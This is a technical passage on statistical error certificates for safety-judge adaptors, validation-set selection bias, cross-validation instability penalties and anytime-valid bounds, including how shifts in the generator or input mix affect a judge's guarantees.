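Adapting a large pretrained model is the most promising case for training-set bounds, because the model already has most of the skill it needs and the change can be very small. Lamb and colleagues adapted five guardrail models, which label text as safe or unsafe, to four sets of labelled examples. The models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights.

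Their smallest adaptor, LoRA-GT, changes the 32 layers of Llama-Guard-3-8B as follows:

1. Fix a random direction of change for every weight matrix before training. It combines the main directions of the matrix itself with a small random matrix, so a decoder can rebuild it from a seed.
2. Train one number per layer. It sets how far all the matrices in that layer move along their fixed directions.
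3. Round each number to −1, 0 or +1 times a scale that all layers share.

After rounding, each layer is either unchanged or shifted by a shared amount in one of two opposite directions. The 32 values take two bits each and the shared scale takes 16, for a total of 80 bits. An earlier version of the adaptor stored a separate scale for every layer and needed 576 bits.

A code that also marks its own length takes 91 bits. At δ = 0.05, the square-root penalty is

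√( (91·ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n) ),

or about 0.16 for n = 1,344 and 0.01 for n = 300,567. The next table compares this penalty with the certificates and test errors across the five models. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Examples | Penalty for 80-bit adaptor | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | Standard LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4 | 36.0–39.5 | 14.3–20.4 | 8.7–11.2 |
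| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 15.7 | 25.8–30.5 | 13.4–20.2 | 8.0–11.6 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 3.4 | 17.8–32.2 | 13.9–28.2 | 10.6–11.8 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 1.0 | 16.9–22.6 | 16.2–21.3 | 14.0–14.6 |

The certificates use the KL form, so on the two small datasets they are closer to the test error than the square-root penalty would imply. They also include a penalty for choosing among settings. Most of the best adaptors on the small datasets had one number per layer, rounded to two bits. On BeaverTails, four of the five certificates come from longer adaptors, rounded to four bits.

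Rounding to two bits raised training error by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for four bits. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model with one number per layer, using two bits instead of four lowers the square-root penalty by about 5 points at n = 1,344 but by only 0.3 points at n = 300,567. The extra error is therefore worth accepting only on a small sample.

Standard LoRA takes 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe, and its error certificate is 100% in every case, even on BeaverTails. But it is more accurate than LoRA-GT, whose error rate is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher on BeaverTails and usually higher by a wider margin on the smaller datasets. Lamb and colleagues found that most of the lost accuracy comes from training so few parameters, not from the rounding.

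They also certify the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). A judge that always answers fifty-fifty scores 25%. The Brier certificates are 12.9% to 16.0% on BeaverTails but 30.7% to 33.7% on Egida, so the Egida certificates do not show that the judge is better than one that always answers fifty-fifty.

An unadapted guardrail model did not learn from the labelled examples, so it needs no description and all of the examples can serve as its test set. With 1,344 examples, its margin by the square-root formula is 3.3 points, against 15.7 for the 80-bit adaptor. Adaptation must therefore cut the measured error by more than 12 points to lower the upper bound. On BeaverTails, a cut of about one point is enough. The published per-model results cover only adapted judges, so they do not show whether adaptation cut the error by enough.

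### Certificates against validation bounds

Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with KL bounds computed from held-out examples, and varied the held-out share from 0.1% to 50%. On every dataset, the certificate was lower than the held-out bound when the share was small. The gap reached 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation, but at a share of 0.1% the Egida validation set has only about one example.

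The validation bound became the lower of the two at a share of about 10% on Egida (79 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (134 examples), and at about 1% on Aegis (290 examples). On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other at every share. The crossing formula gives one possible reason why the bounds cross so early on Aegis. The best adaptor for Llama-Guard-3-8B on that dataset has four numbers per layer at four bits each, about 530 bits in total, and with an adaptor of that size the margins are equal at a share of 0.8%.

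Lamb and colleagues consider it a limitation that a validation bound is the same for a 1,000-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor with equal held-out error. This matters to someone studying why models generalise, but it is an advantage for someone who only needs a guarantee, because held-out data can certify an accurate model that has no short description.

This advantage is large on Egida, where Lamb and colleagues had 792 training examples and 196 test examples. For the smallest model, the best of six standard LoRA configurations had a test error of 8.7%. The KL bound from the 196 test examples, corrected for the choice among six configurations, is about 16%, while the LoRA-GT certificate is 36.7%. Adding the test examples to the certificate's sample would lower its square-root penalty only from 20.4 to 18.3 percentage points.

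Certificates can also be used to select between adaptors. On one model, Lamb and colleagues chose among nine LoRA-GT settings, once by the lowest certificate and once by the lowest error on a 10% validation split. Averaged over the four datasets, the test error was 21.7% when selecting by certificate and 20.9% when selecting by validation error. On Egida, selecting by certificate gave the shortest adaptor, with a test error of 20.4%, against 16.8% when selecting by validation error. When the complexity term dominates the bound, selecting by certificate can thus favour models that are too simple.

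### A validation set also has a complexity term

If we use held-out examples to choose the best of K models, the counting bound applies, with the K candidates as the class and the validation set as the sample. The margin for n validation examples becomes

√( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

For K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the choice has the following effect.

| Validation examples | Margin for one fixed model | Margin for the best of 1,000 |
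|---|---|---|
| 134 | 10.6 points | 19.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |

A training-set bound must also account for the choice among candidates, but its sample is larger and its numerator already includes the model's description length. If both methods choose among 1,000 candidates, the held-out share of the data at which an 80-bit adaptor and a validation set have equal margins rises from 4.5% to 13.6%.

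Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) point out in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that if a search depends on validation results, K must count every model the search could have reached, including those never trained. Suppose a search runs for 100 rounds, and the only feedback after each round is whether the latest model beat the best so far. There are 2^100 possible sequences of feedback, and each could lead to a different final model. With 10,000 validation examples, the margin is 6.0 points, compared with 1.9 for 100 models fixed in advance.

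Even so, the margin grows slowly. For a billion reachable models and 10,000 examples at δ = 0.1, Kawaguchi and colleagues' formula gives 6.9 points under its most cautious assumptions, and 0.5 points if the losses vary very little. Their paper lists the 6.9 figure for a trillion models, but the formula gives 7.9 for that many. The simpler formula above gives 3.4 points for a billion models, because it uses the 0-to-1 range of the losses.

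On small validation sets, people often ignore this margin and report errors that are far too low. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) collects several published examples. In one, tuning a classifier on 64 examples gave a validation error of about 4% and a test error of about 20%. In another, the labels were random, so every classifier had a true error of 50%, but the one chosen from 100,000 had an average cross-validation error of 16.8%.

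### Correcting cross-validation for instability

In k-fold cross-validation, the data is split into k parts, or folds, and each is left out of training in turn. Every example serves for both training and testing, but choosing the settings with the lowest average error creates the same bias as with any other validation set. Cory-Wright and Gómez add a penalty for instability. For each fold, they measure how much the loss on each example changes when that fold is left out of training, and average the changes over all the examples. They then take the largest of these averages.

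They prove that, with high probability, the test error of every candidate is at most its cross-validation error, plus a term that grows with its instability, plus terms that are the same for all candidates. For losses between 0 and 1, one of the shared terms is

√( k·ln(2kK/δ) / (2n) ),

which is 15.7 points for five folds, 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A single hold-out of 200 examples has a margin of 13.8 points for the same choice. The instability term also contains an allowance that must cover every change in loss the learner could produce on any training set, and this could be very large for a network that can memorise its data. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer stable candidates more than it gives a practical certificate.

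Their selection rule minimises cross-validation error plus λ times instability. An outer round of cross-validation chooses λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary cross-validation. On 13 regression datasets, the rule lowered average test error by 5.6% for sparse linear regression and 6.8% for decision trees. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the chosen model's error by 12.3% for sparse regression and 10.3% for trees, while the outer round overestimated it by 5.8% and 0.2%.

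Cory-Wright and Gómez prove for a simplified form of ridge regression that the penalty helps when the data are noisy and hurts when the signal is strong. In their simulations, the gains were up to 6% and the losses up to 2%. The method can also multiply the number of training runs by the product of k and the number of λ values it tries.

### Certificates that allow stopping at any time

People who label examples one at a time often watch the error as it settles and stop when it looks good enough. An ordinary bound is not valid in this case, because it assumes that the sample size did not depend on the results. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) gives a bound that holds at all sample sizes at once, and applies it to recipes for running a language model. Each recipe fixes a prompt, the number of answers to sample, a way to combine them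 and similar settings.

They first tested the usual practice with 25 recipes for GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They computed a standard 95% upper limit on the error of the recipe that did best on the calibration examples. The limit was lower than that recipe's error on held-out problems in 22.5% of random splits, rather than the expected 5% or so.

Their theorem starts from a prior P over recipes, fixed before the calibration data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every sample size n and every distribution Q over recipes,

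kl(measured error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n·n(n+1)/δ) ) / n.

The new factor n(n+1) comes from applying the PAC-Bayes theorem at each n with a failure probability of δ/(n(n+1)). These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the bound holds whenever someone decides to stop. If P gives K recipes equal weight and Q puts all its weight on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is ln K.

In one experiment they chose among four recipes that sample 1, 3, 5 or 9 answers and take the most common one. After 659 calibration problems, the chosen recipe had a certificate of 10.9% and a held-out error of 3.9%. If its calibration error was also 3.9%, the KL bound would have been about 6.0% with the recipe and sample size fixed in advance, and about 6.6% for the best of four recipes at a fixed sample size. On that assumption, choosing among the recipes adds about 0.6 percentage points to the bound, and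 being able to stop at any time adds about 4.3.

Li and Long prove that a certificate that holds for any of K interchangeable recipes must include a penalty of about ln K in the worst case, apart from terms that grow like ln n. A recipe that someone invents after seeing the results has no prior weight, so the certificate does not cover it.

### When the inputs or the generator change

The guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, however much data is held out or however short the description is. For a safety judge, that distribution includes both the prompts and the model that answers them. The responses in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B and those in Aegis from Mistral-7B, both early open models. A certificate of 16.9% on BeaverTails therefore bounds the judge's error on Alpaca-7B's responses but not on a newer model's.

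Egida's responses come from a mixture of ten models. The certificate covers the mixture but, as Lamb and colleagues point out, not the individual models. If each model had supplied a tenth of the responses, being wrong about every response from one of them would add only 10 percentage points to a judge's overall error.

We can still bound the error if we know the share s of the judge's inputs that is of a new kind. If the rest follow the old distribution, the error is at most (1 − s) × the old ceiling + s. With a ceiling of 17% and a new attack in 10% of the inputs, it is at most 25.3%. In practice s is rarely known, and attackers will repeat whatever gets past the judge, which increases s.

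A change in how often unsafe responses occur also matters, because the certificate limits only the overall error rate. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 5% but misses all the unsafe responses.

Recomputing the certificate after a known change, such as a new generator, takes few new labelled examples if the adaptor stays the same. The adaptor did not learn from those examples, so they form an ordinary test set and the bound needs no complexity term. With 500 new examples and a measured error of 10%, the KL upper bound on the true error is 13.6% at δ = 0.05. If the developers also use those 500 examples to train a new 80-bit adaptor, the square-root bound adds 25.7 percentage points to the measured error, compared with 5.5 for testing the old adaptor.

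Developers can also keep labelling a random sample of the judge's live inputs. To check the running error and stop at any time, they need Li and Long's bound, which raises the 13.6% to about 20%. The sample must include responses that the judge let through, because the unsafe responses it missed are among them.

Even this bound assumes that the distribution stays the same during monitoring. If the error was 10% on 5,000 old examples and is 40% on 500 new ones, the pooled error is only 12.7%, so the count has to start again whenever the generator, the system prompt or the mix of prompts changes. Agreement between repeated answers cannot replace the new labels. Li and Long tested two language models on 500 harder maths problems, and each model's most common answer was wrong on more than a quarter of them.
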